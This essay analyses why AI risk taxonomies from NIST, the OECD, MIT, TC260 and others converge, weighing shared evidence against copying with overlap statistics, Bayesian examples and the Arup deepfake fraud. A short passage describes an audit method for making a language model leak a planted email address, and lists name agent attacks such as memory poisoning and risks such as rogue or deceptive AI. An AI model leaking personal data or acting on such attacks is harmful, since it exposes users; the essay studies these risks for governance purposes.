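# Why AI Risk Taxonomies Converge: Shared Evidence or Copying

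## What AI risk lists are and who writes them

An AI risk taxonomy is a list that sorts the possible harms of artificial intelligence, or their causes, into named categories such as privacy, discrimination or misuse. Governments, standards bodies, universities, AI companies and auditors all publish them. Most are recent. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gathered 74 such documents, and all but five appeared after 2020.

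Many taxonomies are part of a framework, a longer document on how an organisation can manage AI risk. One of the best known frameworks, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes four activities (govern, map, measure and manage), and a 2024 supplement on generative AI adds a list of twelve risk areas. The lists vary greatly in length. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has five broad principles, while the academic taxonomy AIR 2024 has 314 types of risk in four tiers.

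### What the lists are for

Auditors use a list to decide what to test. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) show how their audit firm, Eticas, tests for one entry, the leakage of personal information. The tester places an email address in the text that a language model is working from, then tries to make the model reveal it. An early version of GPT-4 never disclosed the address when the prompt contained no example of disclosure, but it did so in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three. Eticas converts each rate into a severity score and bases the grade on the worst score. In this case the grade was E, the lowest available. The rates come from a public benchmark, not a client's system, and the firm describes its severity thresholds as a first pass. The choice of categories also affects which risks are graded. Copyright has no category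 of its own in the Eticas taxonomy, so an audit that relies on the taxonomy alone will produce no grade for it.

Laws use risk categories to decide who has to do what. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels, from prohibited to minimal risk. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, must run a risk management system under Article 9 and keep technical documentation under Article 11. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) points out that these duties require large volumes of information that can go out of date quickly, and that some of the Act's obligations had still not taken effect in July 2026. In Canada, federal projects that automate decisions about people must first complete a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation, according to *Overview of Risk Assessment and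 Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026). The score places the system on one of four levels, and the top level, which covers matters such as parole and immigration, requires outside peer review.

A risk list can also be the basis for testing AI models. AIR 2024 lists 314 types of risk drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen corporate policies, and a companion benchmark, AIR-Bench, tests models against those types.

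Inside companies, a risk list is usually a checklist. Slattery and colleagues, whose taxonomy has 24 subdomains, recommend that developers go through them during design reviews. A buyer can also use the same headings in a questionnaire for vendors. The number of competing lists makes this harder. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that regulators cannot easily compare audits from different providers, and that clients cannot tell how much an audit covers.

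### Risk, harm and incident

A risk is a possible harm, a harm is damage that has occurred, and an incident is a recorded event in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. A fraud against the engineering company Arup illustrates all three.

In early 2024, fraudsters impersonated Arup's chief financial officer and several colleagues on a video call with a finance employee in Hong Kong. They used deepfakes, which are synthetic video and audio that imitate real people. The employee transferred HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to them.

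Before the call, Arup shared this risk with any company that approves payments remotely. *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, an OECD paper by Perset and Aranda (2024), treats risk as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. The AI Act uses much the same definition. Some management standards define risk differently. Leone de Castris explains in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations* that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The two definitions can lead a company to look for different dangers. A firm that looks only at its own objectives may overlook a product that makes money and works as intended but is addictive to some of its users.

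The harm to Arup was the lost money. Perset and Aranda count financial loss as harm to property, one of four groups in the OECD definition. The others cover health, critical infrastructure, and legal and human rights. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for measuring the severity of AI harms, explicitly includes psychological damage in its definition, so it would also cover any distress to the employee.

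The Arup fraud became an incident when someone recorded it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 634* collects 30 reports of it, most from the press. If the employee had phoned London and stopped the payment, the classification would have depended on who kept the record. The OECD calls a near miss a "hazard" and reserves "incident" for events that caused harm. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) note in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that the AI Incident Database also accepts near harms. Databases don't include frauds that victims keep quiet about, even though these are also harms.

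In November 2026, Woollacott reported in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* on US charges over an alleged scheme of the same type as the Arup case and about five times the size.

### Three families of lists

Security lists name ways to attack an AI system. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, publishes a list for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Its entries include:

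- tool misuse
- memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information an agent stores for later use
- unsafe code execution

The natural reader is an engineer with a system to defend.

Governance lists name harms to people and society. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes a taxonomy from researchers at Google DeepMind as one of the most widely used. It has six groups:

- representation and toxicity
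- misinformation
- information and safety
- malicious use
- human autonomy and integrity
- socioeconomic and environmental harms

Policymakers and ethics teams are the usual audience, and the lists often draw on human rights law as well as on computer science.

Safety lists name dangerous capabilities and loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. An example by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which Irigoyen and colleagues summarise, divides catastrophic risks into four:

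- malicious use
- AI race conditions, in which competitors cut corners to get ahead
- organisational risks
- rogue AI

Other lists in this family are organised by capability. The relevant entry in the MIT taxonomy includes deception, weapons development, cyber-offence and self-proliferation (a system's ability to spread copies of itself). Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, publish safety policies organised this way.

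The families overlap, but they classify the Arup fraud differently. The fraudsters deceived a person and didn't need to break into an AI system, so a list of attacks on AI systems has no obvious place for the fraud. On the DeepMind list, it is clearly malicious use. The Hendrycks list also has a malicious use category, but that category is about catastrophes, and a $25 million loss at one company is far too small to count as one.

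Who writes a list affects what is on it. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) reviewed earlier taxonomies and concluded that they tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases. It found that the OECD writes for policymakers, Microsoft for developers and NIST for the wider AI community, while very little addresses the general public. In response, the group recruited more than 25 volunteers through an open call and worked from a repository of over 1,500 incidents and issues. Their approach is slanted too, because they deliberately restricted it to near-term risks and documented harms. Eticas acknowledges the same problem in its own list, where the best-developed categories are the ones it had to make testable for repeated client work. The firm calls the structure "a residue of practice, not a neutral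 partition of the risk space."

### Ways of sorting

Two authors with the same dangers in mind can still produce lists that look quite different, because there are several ways to sort the dangers.

The MIT repository has one scheme that sorts risks by cause. It classifies them by whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. A second scheme sorts risks roughly by type of harm. Its seven domains range from discrimination to failures of AI systems, though some of its headings describe conduct, such as fraud, more than damage.

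A list can also sort risks by who is harmed. *AI Harmonics* does this alongside type of harm, and counts how often each group of people or organisations appears among the incidents of each type. Other lists sort risks by stage of a system's life. *Astra* (2026), a risk assessment framework, separates development, deployment and usage. IBM's AI Risk Atlas separates a model's input, inference (the step in which a trained model processes a request) and output, and adds groups for non-technical and agentic risks.

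The table shows how the Arup fraud is classified under several of these schemes. The *Astra* entries are based on how that framework treats deepfakes and malicious use in general. The other entries are labels attached to this specific case in the AI Incident Database, which applies both MIT schemes, and in the OECD's incident monitor, under the title *AI Deepfake CFO Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024).

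| Way of sorting | Source of the label | Category for the Arup fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | AI Incident Database, MIT scheme | AI, intentional |
| Cause | *Astra* | End user, intentional |
| Type of harm | OECD monitor | Economic/property |
| Type of harm or conduct | AI Incident Database, MIT scheme | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Who is harmed | OECD monitor | Business |
| Who is harmed | AI Incident Database | The finance employee and Arup |
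| Stage | AI Incident Database, MIT scheme | Post-deployment |
| Stage | *Astra* | Usage |

Most of these answers are compatible because they answer different questions, but the two entries on cause conflict. Software assigned the MIT labels in the AI Incident Database and gave the cause as "AI", although the same page lists scammers as the people who deployed the technology. In the MIT scheme, "human" covers risks that follow from human decisions or actions, which fits a planned fraud much better, so the label is probably a mistake. Any count of incidents by cause that uses these labels will include this error. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether outside users can apply their categories reliably.

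A small change in the facts can also change an event's category under one scheme but not under another. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who paid €830,000 to someone who used deepfakes to pose as the actor Brad Pitt. Her case matches Arup's by cause, conduct and stage, but differs by who is harmed, since the victim is an individual rather than a business.

Some lists mix harms with their causes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give the example of catalogues that place "discriminatory outcomes", which are a harm, next to "dataset bias", which is a way for that harm to come about, and a lack of diversity in the development team, which is a possible root cause. A single problem can then appear as three separate risks, and a comparison of two such lists may find more or less agreement than there really is.

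### Why lists might agree

Although these lists differ in purpose and in how they sort risks, the same broad headings appear on many of them. This agreement between organisations on which categories to include is called convergence. It has several possible explanations, and fraud is a convenient example for testing them.

Two teams may both list fraud because both looked at cases and found plenty of it. Their agreement would then come from shared evidence and would be a good reason to take the category seriously. The reason is stronger when the evidence includes more separate cases. The editors of the AI Incident Database remarked in 2025 that the Arup fraud had become a recurring reference in reports on AI scams, so a dozen documents may cite the same event.

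The second team may instead have copied the heading from the first team's list without checking it independently. In that case, the two lists would look the same as if each team had done its own research, but the second would add no evidence for the category.

Laws can also lead risk lists to agree. Perset and Aranda aligned the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident with the one then being negotiated for the AI Act, and Eticas maps its categories to 18 outside frameworks, including the Act. A company that must show that it complies with a law has good reason to adopt the law's categories, regardless of what is in the incident records.

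The remaining possibility is that the headings are too broad to disagree about. Almost any list of AI risks would have room for "malicious use" or "privacy", whoever wrote it and whatever they had read. The same heading may also cover different dangers in different lists. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking sensitive training data or to freedom from government surveillance.

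## How far the lists agree

The largest measurement of agreement comes from the AI Risk Repository, the MIT catalogue of 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases, screened about 8,000 titles and abstracts with help from machine-learning software, and read 91 documents in full. Of these, 43 qualified, and the team later added 31 that experts recommended. To qualify, a document had to be in English and propose its own classification of risks that apply across several sectors.

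The team extracted 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping the original wording where possible. It then sorted them into a fixed set of categories, called a coding frame. The frame, adapted from an earlier taxonomy by researchers at Google DeepMind, has seven broad domains and 24 subdomains. About 87% of the entries fitted it. The rest gave too little detail or weren't risks under the team's definition.

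The lists agree fairly well on domains. Safety problems and failures of AI systems appear in 78% of documents, socioeconomic and environmental harm in 77%, and malicious use in 73%. Even the least common domain, misinformation, appears in 47%. The average document covers nearly five of the seven domains (67%).

Agreement is much weaker at the level of subdomains. The median document covers 8 of the 24, and the range runs from 1 to 20. Only five subdomains appear in more than half of the documents:

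- unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (63%)
- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%)
- loss of privacy (56%)
- lack of capability or robustness (56%)
- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (51%)

Risks from interactions between several AI agents appear in 7% of documents. AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could themselves be harmed, appears in two documents (3%).

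These percentages are shares of documents, some of which come from the same people. Three papers on the harms of language models and other generative AI share a first author at Google DeepMind, and two documents are successive editions of one international report. Also, only one reviewer coded each risk, although the team discussed difficult cases.

### Measuring overlap

Coverage, the share of a coding frame's categories that a list mentions, describes one list at a time. To compare several lists, one can measure their overlap by dividing the number of categories that all the lists include by the number that at least one includes. If one list has privacy and fraud, and another has privacy and bias, they share one category out of three, an overlap of 33%. For two lists, statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard index.

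The coding tables from Slattery and colleagues contain enough detail to calculate overlap for both domains and subdomains. The table below does so for four general lists from very different publishers:

- NIST's generative AI profile, the 2024 supplement with twelve risk areas
- the *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity
- AIR 2024, which Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, built from government and company policies
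- the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, by a group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio

| Lists compared | Overlap in domains | Overlap in subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and TC260 | 7 of 7 (100%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| NIST and AIR 2024 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| NIST and the Safety Report | 5 of 7 (71%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| TC260 and AIR 2024 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
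| TC260 and the Safety Report | 5 of 7 (71%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| AIR 2024 and the Safety Report | 4 of 6 (67%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| All four | 4 of 7 (57%) | 4 of 19 (21%) |

The American and Chinese lists agree completely on domains but share only 39% of their subdomains. Across all four lists, the overlap is 57% for domains and 21% for subdomains. The four subdomains on every list are discrimination; loss of privacy; disinformation and surveillance; and cyberattacks and weapons.

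Two lists can cover the same domain without sharing any of its subdomains. The NIST profile and the Safety Report both count as covering the safety and failures of AI systems. Within that domain, the NIST profile covers only lack of transparency, while the Safety Report covers two others, AI systems that pursue their own goals and AI systems that perform unreliably.

Some overlap in domains is unavoidable. The NIST and TC260 lists cover all seven domains, and the other two cover five each. Any two lists that each cover five of the seven must share at least three, and these two share four. If the five domains in each were chosen at random, they would share 3.6 on average.

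The result for subdomains is more surprising. The four lists cover 10, 15, 11 and 11 of the 24 subdomains. If the subdomains on each list had been chosen at random, about 1.3 would be expected to appear on all four lists, but four do. The 21% is therefore better evidence of convergence than the 57%, even though it is lower. Part of the excess may be because the four subdomains are broad. The one on cyberattacks and weapons includes everything from malware to biological weapons, so a general list would almost certainly include it.

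The figures also depend on which lists one chooses. Adding the overview of catastrophic risks by Hendrycks and colleagues reduces the overlap to two of seven domains and two of 20 subdomains. Both remaining subdomains concern malicious use.

The measured overlap also depends on coding decisions, because the MIT team put each risk only in its most relevant category, even when it fitted several. NIST's twelve areas include information security, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues note, but the MIT team listed nothing from NIST under security vulnerabilities and attacks. The coders may have placed that risk under cyberattacks instead. Counting it in both categories would raise the overlap between NIST and TC260 only from 39% to 44%.

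The highest overlap in subdomains, 63%, is between TC260 and AIR 2024. AIR 2024 draws on government documents that include a set of security requirements TC260 published, so the two lists are not independent.

### Company policies and government rules

AIR 2024 allows a more detailed comparison. It draws on government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and on 16 company policies from nine AI developers. Zeng and colleagues went through each document line by line without using language models, which might have introduced errors. The taxonomy has four tiers, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories.

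The team grouped the company policies into 13 sets. Only four of the 45 third-tier categories appear in every set:

- unauthorised privacy violations
- types of sensitive data
- harassment
- other unlawful or criminal activities

Three more categories appear in all but one of the sets: celebrating suffering, monetised sexual content and child sexual abuse content. None of the policies covers the disempowerment of workers, a concern raised in the October 2023 US executive order on AI, which the next administration revoked.

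One tier further down, the taxonomy divides harassment into 11 kinds of behaviour, such as bullying, threats and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Every company has a rule against harassment, but no company's policy names more than six of the 11.

For governments, Zeng and colleagues say that seven of the 45 third-tier categories (16%) are common to all three jurisdictions, but they then name ten (22%). The ten include three of the four categories that every company mentions, all but harassment. One of the three is "other unlawful or criminal activities", and agreement on that heading means very little, because a company that forbids illegal uses of its product has only promised to follow the law, whatever that law is.

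Local law sometimes explains the differences between the lists. The policies of DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese companies in the sample, each cover more than 90% of the risk categories in China's rules on generative AI. DeepSeek and Baidu are also the only companies in the sample with policies on disrupting social order, a category that none of the American or European rules contains.

Fine-grained comparisons may well exaggerate disagreement. Google's policy has one general sentence about content with unfair effects on people with protected characteristics, while some other companies name almost all of the 20 characteristics in the taxonomy. Google's sentence could forbid everything on the longer lists. Mistral relies on a broad ban on illegal content instead of listing particular harms to society. In both cases, a missing entry may only mean that the company wrote a shorter policy.

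DeepSeek's platform terms address nearly all of the 17 third-tier categories on content safety, but the licence for its downloadable model addresses only five in detail. The company wrote both documents at about the same time, so the gap probably has more to do with their different purposes than with a change in its view of the dangers.

The number 314 also needs careful interpretation, because 42% of the categories are combinations. The team paired each type of privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, which produced 72 categories, and each discriminatory activity with each protected characteristic, which produced another 60. A policy that leaves out one type of data can therefore miss several categories at once.

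### When the words mislead

Comparisons also go wrong when people assume that two things are the same because they share a name, or different because their names differ. Slattery and colleagues call these mistakes "jingle jangle fallacies", a term borrowed from psychology.

Comparing lists by their wording can make different risks look the same. "Privacy", for example, can refer to leaks of personal data, which the MIT frame puts under privacy and security, or to government surveillance, which it puts under malicious use. Comparing wording can also hide agreement when lists use different names for one risk. NIST calls false statements by language models "confabulation", many researchers call them "hallucination", and the MIT frame calls them "false or misleading information".

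A comparison of two lists can get the amount of overlap right while matching the wrong categories. Suppose one list contains "privacy", meaning leaks, and "confabulation", while another contains "privacy", meaning surveillance, and "hallucination". A comparison by wording finds one shared category out of three, which is privacy. A comparison by meaning also finds one out of three, but the shared category is false statements, which the lists call "confabulation" and "hallucination". The overlap is 33% both times, even though the first comparison is wrong about every category.

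Researchers have to decide how similar two entries must be to count as the same. OpenAI's policy forbids tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. The policy for Gemma, Google's family of open models, forbids the unlicensed practice of any profession. Zeng and colleagues treat these as largely the same risk, which seems reasonable, but they record accounting and government services as extra categories that only Google mentions. With a stricter or looser standard, they could have found no match or a complete one.

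Galdon Clavell and colleagues handle this problem by grading each match with their 18 outside frameworks as exact, close, broad, narrow or merely related. Of the eight public categories in their audit taxonomy, four have a close or exact match in at least ten frameworks: bias, privacy, security and transparency. (Their text says three and omits transparency, but their table shows that it qualifies.)

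Exact matches are harder to find. For one narrower entry, worse outcomes for protected groups, the firm found no exact matches across eight frameworks, only nine close matches and one broad one. Leakage of personal information had exact matches in four frameworks, including AIR 2024 and the MIT taxonomy. Frameworks may agree more precisely on risks that are easy to describe. A leak is a fairly specific event, while people can disagree about which differences in outcome are unfair.

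The firm also checked its taxonomy against NIST's twelve risk areas and found direct coverage of seven, partial coverage of four and no real coverage of one, intellectual property. The firm was judging its own product and has an interest in showing that the product fits other frameworks. But it reported the gap, which makes the rest of the comparison somewhat more credible.

### An earlier case in AI ethics

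The same pattern appeared several years ago in guidelines on AI ethics. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 sets of principles from companies, governments and other organisations. They grouped the contents under eleven principles, and five of these appeared in more than half of the documents:

| Principle | Documents out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
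| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The guidelines also differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom or what they applied to, and how to put them into practice. On transparency, some recommended that developers disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing how a system uses data or what its limitations are. Many guidelines mentioned privacy without defining it. They assigned responsibility for an AI system's decisions to very different parties, from developers to whole industries, and differed on whether the system itself could be accountable.

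Part of the agreement came from how the researchers grouped the texts. "Justice and fairness" included equality, accessibility, freedom from bias and the right to challenge a decision, so a guideline that recommended only unbiased data and one that recommended only a right of appeal would both count towards the 68.

The principles could also conflict in practice. Jobin and colleagues give the example of collecting larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their personal data. So two organisations could endorse both fairness and privacy and still make opposite decisions about the same dataset.

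The sample was also geographically uneven. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had one of its own. The search covered only five languages, all European, which probably made the imbalance worse.

Guidelines can share omissions as well as principles. Hagendorff's review of 22 guidelines, summarised in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), found that they missed political abuses such as automated propaganda and did not discuss artificial general intelligence. In the more recent MIT sample, 51% of documents cover disinformation and surveillance at scale, and 49% cover AI systems that pursue their own goals. The comparison is rough because ethics guidelines and risk taxonomies are different kinds of document, but it suggests that a topic can go from being nearly absent to appearing in about half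 of lists within a few years.

A few narrow categories, such as discrimination and cyberattacks, appear on many lists even though authors disagree about most of the others. Authors who choose the same heading also put very different risks under it. An account of convergence has to explain both patterns, but 32 of the 74 documents in the MIT repository do not describe in any detail how their authors arrived at the list.

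## How to tell shared evidence from copying

Agreement between lists is evidence about a risk only to the extent that the lists are independent. Two lists are independent if, given the facts about the risk, the content of one does not affect the content of the other. Independent lists still tend to match because the people who write them study the same world, but they match more often on a risk that is real, whereas copied lists match whether or not the risk is real.

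Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. A listener who thinks there is a 50% chance of a storm tomorrow hears two friends predict one. Each friend has seen a forecast that is right 80% of the time, but sometimes misreports it. The first friend's prediction raises the listener's estimate to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends saw different forecasts, but only to 76% if they saw the same one.

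The second friend's matching report still makes it more likely that the first friend read the forecast correctly. But even a hundred friends repeating one forecast could not raise the estimate above 80%, because the forecast is wrong 20% of the time. Similarly, a dozen reports that all cite the Arup fraud leave little doubt that it happened, but they provide almost no evidence of how common such frauds are.

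### What five matching lists are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives a way to calculate the effect of copying. It multiplies the initial odds that a risk is serious by the probability of seeing the evidence if the risk is serious, divided by the probability of seeing it if the risk is minor.

Suppose a team working alone lists a serious risk with probability 0.8 and a minor one with probability 0.3. Each independent list that includes a risk then multiplies the odds that it is serious by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Five such lists multiply the odds by (0.8/0.3)^5, or about 135. A reader who started with even odds would then be more than 99% sure that the risk is serious.

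Now suppose that four of the five teams copy the first team's decision 80% of the time and do their own research the other 20%. Once the first list includes the risk, each later list includes it with one of two probabilities:

- if the risk is serious, 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.96
- if the risk is minor, 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.86

Each later list therefore multiplies the odds by only 0.96/0.86, or about 1.12. The five lists together multiply them by about 4. The reader who started with even odds would be 81% sure after reading all five, compared with 73% after only the first.

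Disagreement is much more informative than agreement here. A later team departs from the first list only when it has done its own research, so an omission is as strong evidence as it would be from a fully independent team. One omission divides the odds by 3.5, which almost cancels the agreement of all five lists in the example. When lists share a source, the entries that later teams removed are therefore worth examining closely.

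The philosopher Alvin Goldman proved the general rule behind this calculation in *Experts* (2001). A follower's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if the follower is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. One of his examples is a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand disciples add nothing to the guru's opinion, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. Someone who agrees with the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs.

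### Counting effective sources

Another approach is to ask how many independent sources would provide as much information as a given set of dependent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the equivalent number is smaller than the actual number, often to a striking degree. A common formula for it comes from survey research, where people who live in the same area tend to give similar answers:

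effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of sources and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. ρ has to measure errors because two perfect lists would match completely even if neither team copied. The table shows the result for different values.

| Correlation between errors | 5 lists | 74 lists | 1,000 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 74 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
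| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the 74 documents in the MIT repository would count as about three independent lists. Adding hundreds more would barely raise that number. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on groups of small language models, points out that the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or 3.3 here.

The inputs to both calculations are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often AI risk lists copy one another or how strongly their errors correlate. Doing so would require a separate record of which risks are in fact serious.

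Researchers can measure the correlation for language models because they can test the models on questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models acting as judges, which makes their votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if they were independent, the expected number would be less than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models had a lower correlation, 0.21, and were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. The value of 0.3 lies between these measurements, but committees of people may be more or less alike than language models.

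The formula also reduces all the relationships between sources to one average. For the nine judges, a method that uses the full pattern of correlations gave almost the same answer, but for the ten, a similar measure gave 6.7 instead of 3.5. A single average could also be misleading for risk lists, which probably form several clusters, such as security lists and safety lists.

### Routes to agreement

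Pilditch and colleagues show that sources can produce the same set of matching reports because they used the same evidence, talked to each other or had similar training, so agreement alone is not enough to tell which of these caused it. Risk lists can come to agree in at least four ways that require no new evidence about the risk.

The first is an informational cascade, in which people reasonably follow earlier decisions and ignore what they know themselves. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the classic model. Applied to risk lists, the model has several teams decide in turn whether to list a risk. Each team has some weak evidence of its own and can see what earlier teams decided, but not why.

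Suppose the first team follows its own evidence and includes the risk. If the second team's evidence also favours inclusion, it does the same. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second team has no reason to prefer either choice. Once both teams have included the risk, the third team has good reason to include it too, even if its own evidence is unfavourable. Later teams then can't infer the third team's evidence from its decision, so the fourth team is in the same position as the third, and so is every team after that.

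If each team's evidence points to the right answer 75% of the time, a cascade settles on the wrong answer about 19% of the time, however many teams take part. Cascades are fragile because they rest on the evidence of the first few teams. In the same example, releasing an average of ten pieces of public evidence per thousand decisions raises the chance of a correct outcome from 81% to 98%.

Teams that write risk lists can avoid a cascade by publishing their reasons, which lets later teams weigh the evidence itself. But many teams give no detailed account of their methods. Adding a heading also takes little effort, while leaving out a risk that later causes a disaster is embarrassing, so mistaken inclusions are probably more common than mistaken omissions.

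Outside pressure can also make organisations alike. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell named three kinds: coercive, mimetic and normative. Larsen's short definitions of these in *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change* (2021) fit risk lists well. Coercive pressure usually comes from legislation. It would explain why the policies of DeepSeek and Baidu cover almost all the categories in China's rules on generative AI. Mimetic pressure leads an organisation to copy others to gain legitimacy, as when a new company takes its headings from NIST because customers recognise them. Normative pressure comes from professional standards, which people carry from one employer to the next.

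Mimetic pressure resembles a cascade, but a team in a cascade copies because it thinks earlier teams were probably right, while a team under mimetic pressure may copy a list it considers poor. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that new evidence can quickly end a cascade, whereas conformity that rests on penalties or a wish to fit in becomes harder to change as more people join.

Drafting with the same language model is a newer way for lists to become similar. OWASP, for example, used ChatGPT to draft one of its lists. Two teams that give a model similar instructions may receive similar headings, even if neither has seen the other's work. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) argue in *Technohybridism* that, in writing generally, people who use the same few models choose from the same pool of suggestions, so their choices become correlated. They cite estimates that, by late 2024, language models had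 helped to write roughly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. Those figures do not cover risk lists, but many organisations that publish press releases also publish risk lists.

Shared tools can cause shared omissions too, because a team that only edits a model's suggestions will not add a risk missing from them. Using different models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. In one large collection, every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and for more accurate models.

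### Categories that cover everything

Some broad headings come more from logic than from evidence. A common division separates misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, from accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added a third perspective, structure, which covers how technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. Its historical example is Europe's railways before the First World War. The railways worked as designed, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to make quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which may have contributed to the outbreak of war.

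Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a complement to accidents and misuse. They did not claim that the three categories cover everything, but the categories come close. Either someone meant to cause the harm or nobody did, and if nobody did, the system either malfunctioned or worked as designed. Two teams could both arrive at these headings without examining any incidents. In the Bayesian calculation, a heading that every team would include whatever the facts has a probability of 1 under both shared evidence and copying, so it leaves the odds unchanged no matter how many lists contain it.

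The philosopher Zach Barnett argues that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that twenty experts would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one expert's belief. *Malicious use* is a predictable heading for an AI risk taxonomy, so agreement on it is less informative than agreement on a heading such as *memory poisoning*, which is much harder to predict.

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, is designed to be exhaustive. It classifies risks with a decision tree based on whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were united and whether they acted deliberately. *TASRA* warns that covering every case does not make a taxonomy useful. For example, sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would be exhaustive but worthless.

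Broad categories can also hide disagreement about individual cases. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a fatal crash in 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that sudden stops would make the car look worse than its competitors. Nobody meant to hurt anyone, so the crash looks like an accident. Negligence seems to describe the engineers' decision better, and a commenter on the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligence between accident and misuse. The crash also had a structural cause, the pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, another forum post, accepts that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse. Three teams could therefore all use the categories of accident,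 misuse and structural risk but each put this crash in a different one.

### Signs of a common source

Anthropologists encountered a version of this problem in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage and family customs in about 350 societies. He argued that customs found together in many of them were causally connected. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were separate cases. If neighbouring peoples had borrowed a pair of customs from one another, or inherited them from common ancestors, Tylor was counting one case several times. This became known as Galton's problem.

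One response to dependence between lists is to count related lists as one. In the MIT repository, merging the three related Google DeepMind papers, and the two editions of one report, reduces the total only from 74 to 71. If dependence is a serious problem, most of it must therefore be between lists that are less obviously related.

Textual criticism, the study of how copyists passed on old texts, offers a way to detect copying. An editor may have dozens of handwritten copies of a work but no original. Two copies with the same correct sentence could have got it from any accurate manuscript, so the match does not show how they are related. If both contain the same nonsensical name, one scribe probably copied from the other, or both used an earlier manuscript with that mistake. The method works only for mistakes that two scribes are unlikely to make separately. Many scribes skipped a line when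 the same word appeared twice, so a shared omission of this kind is weak evidence of copying.

Risk lists rarely contain obvious mistakes, but they do contain odd choices, such as NIST's use of "confabulation" instead of the more common "hallucination". If a later list has "confabulation" as a heading, the term probably came from NIST, directly or through another document. The heading "privacy" doesn't indicate a list's source, even if it is accurate.

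The order of headings can also be a clue to copying. Five headings can be arranged in 120 ways, so two lists are unlikely to share an arbitrary order by chance. It doesn't help when the order follows a rule. NIST's twelve risk areas are in alphabetical order, so any alphabetical list of the same names would match.

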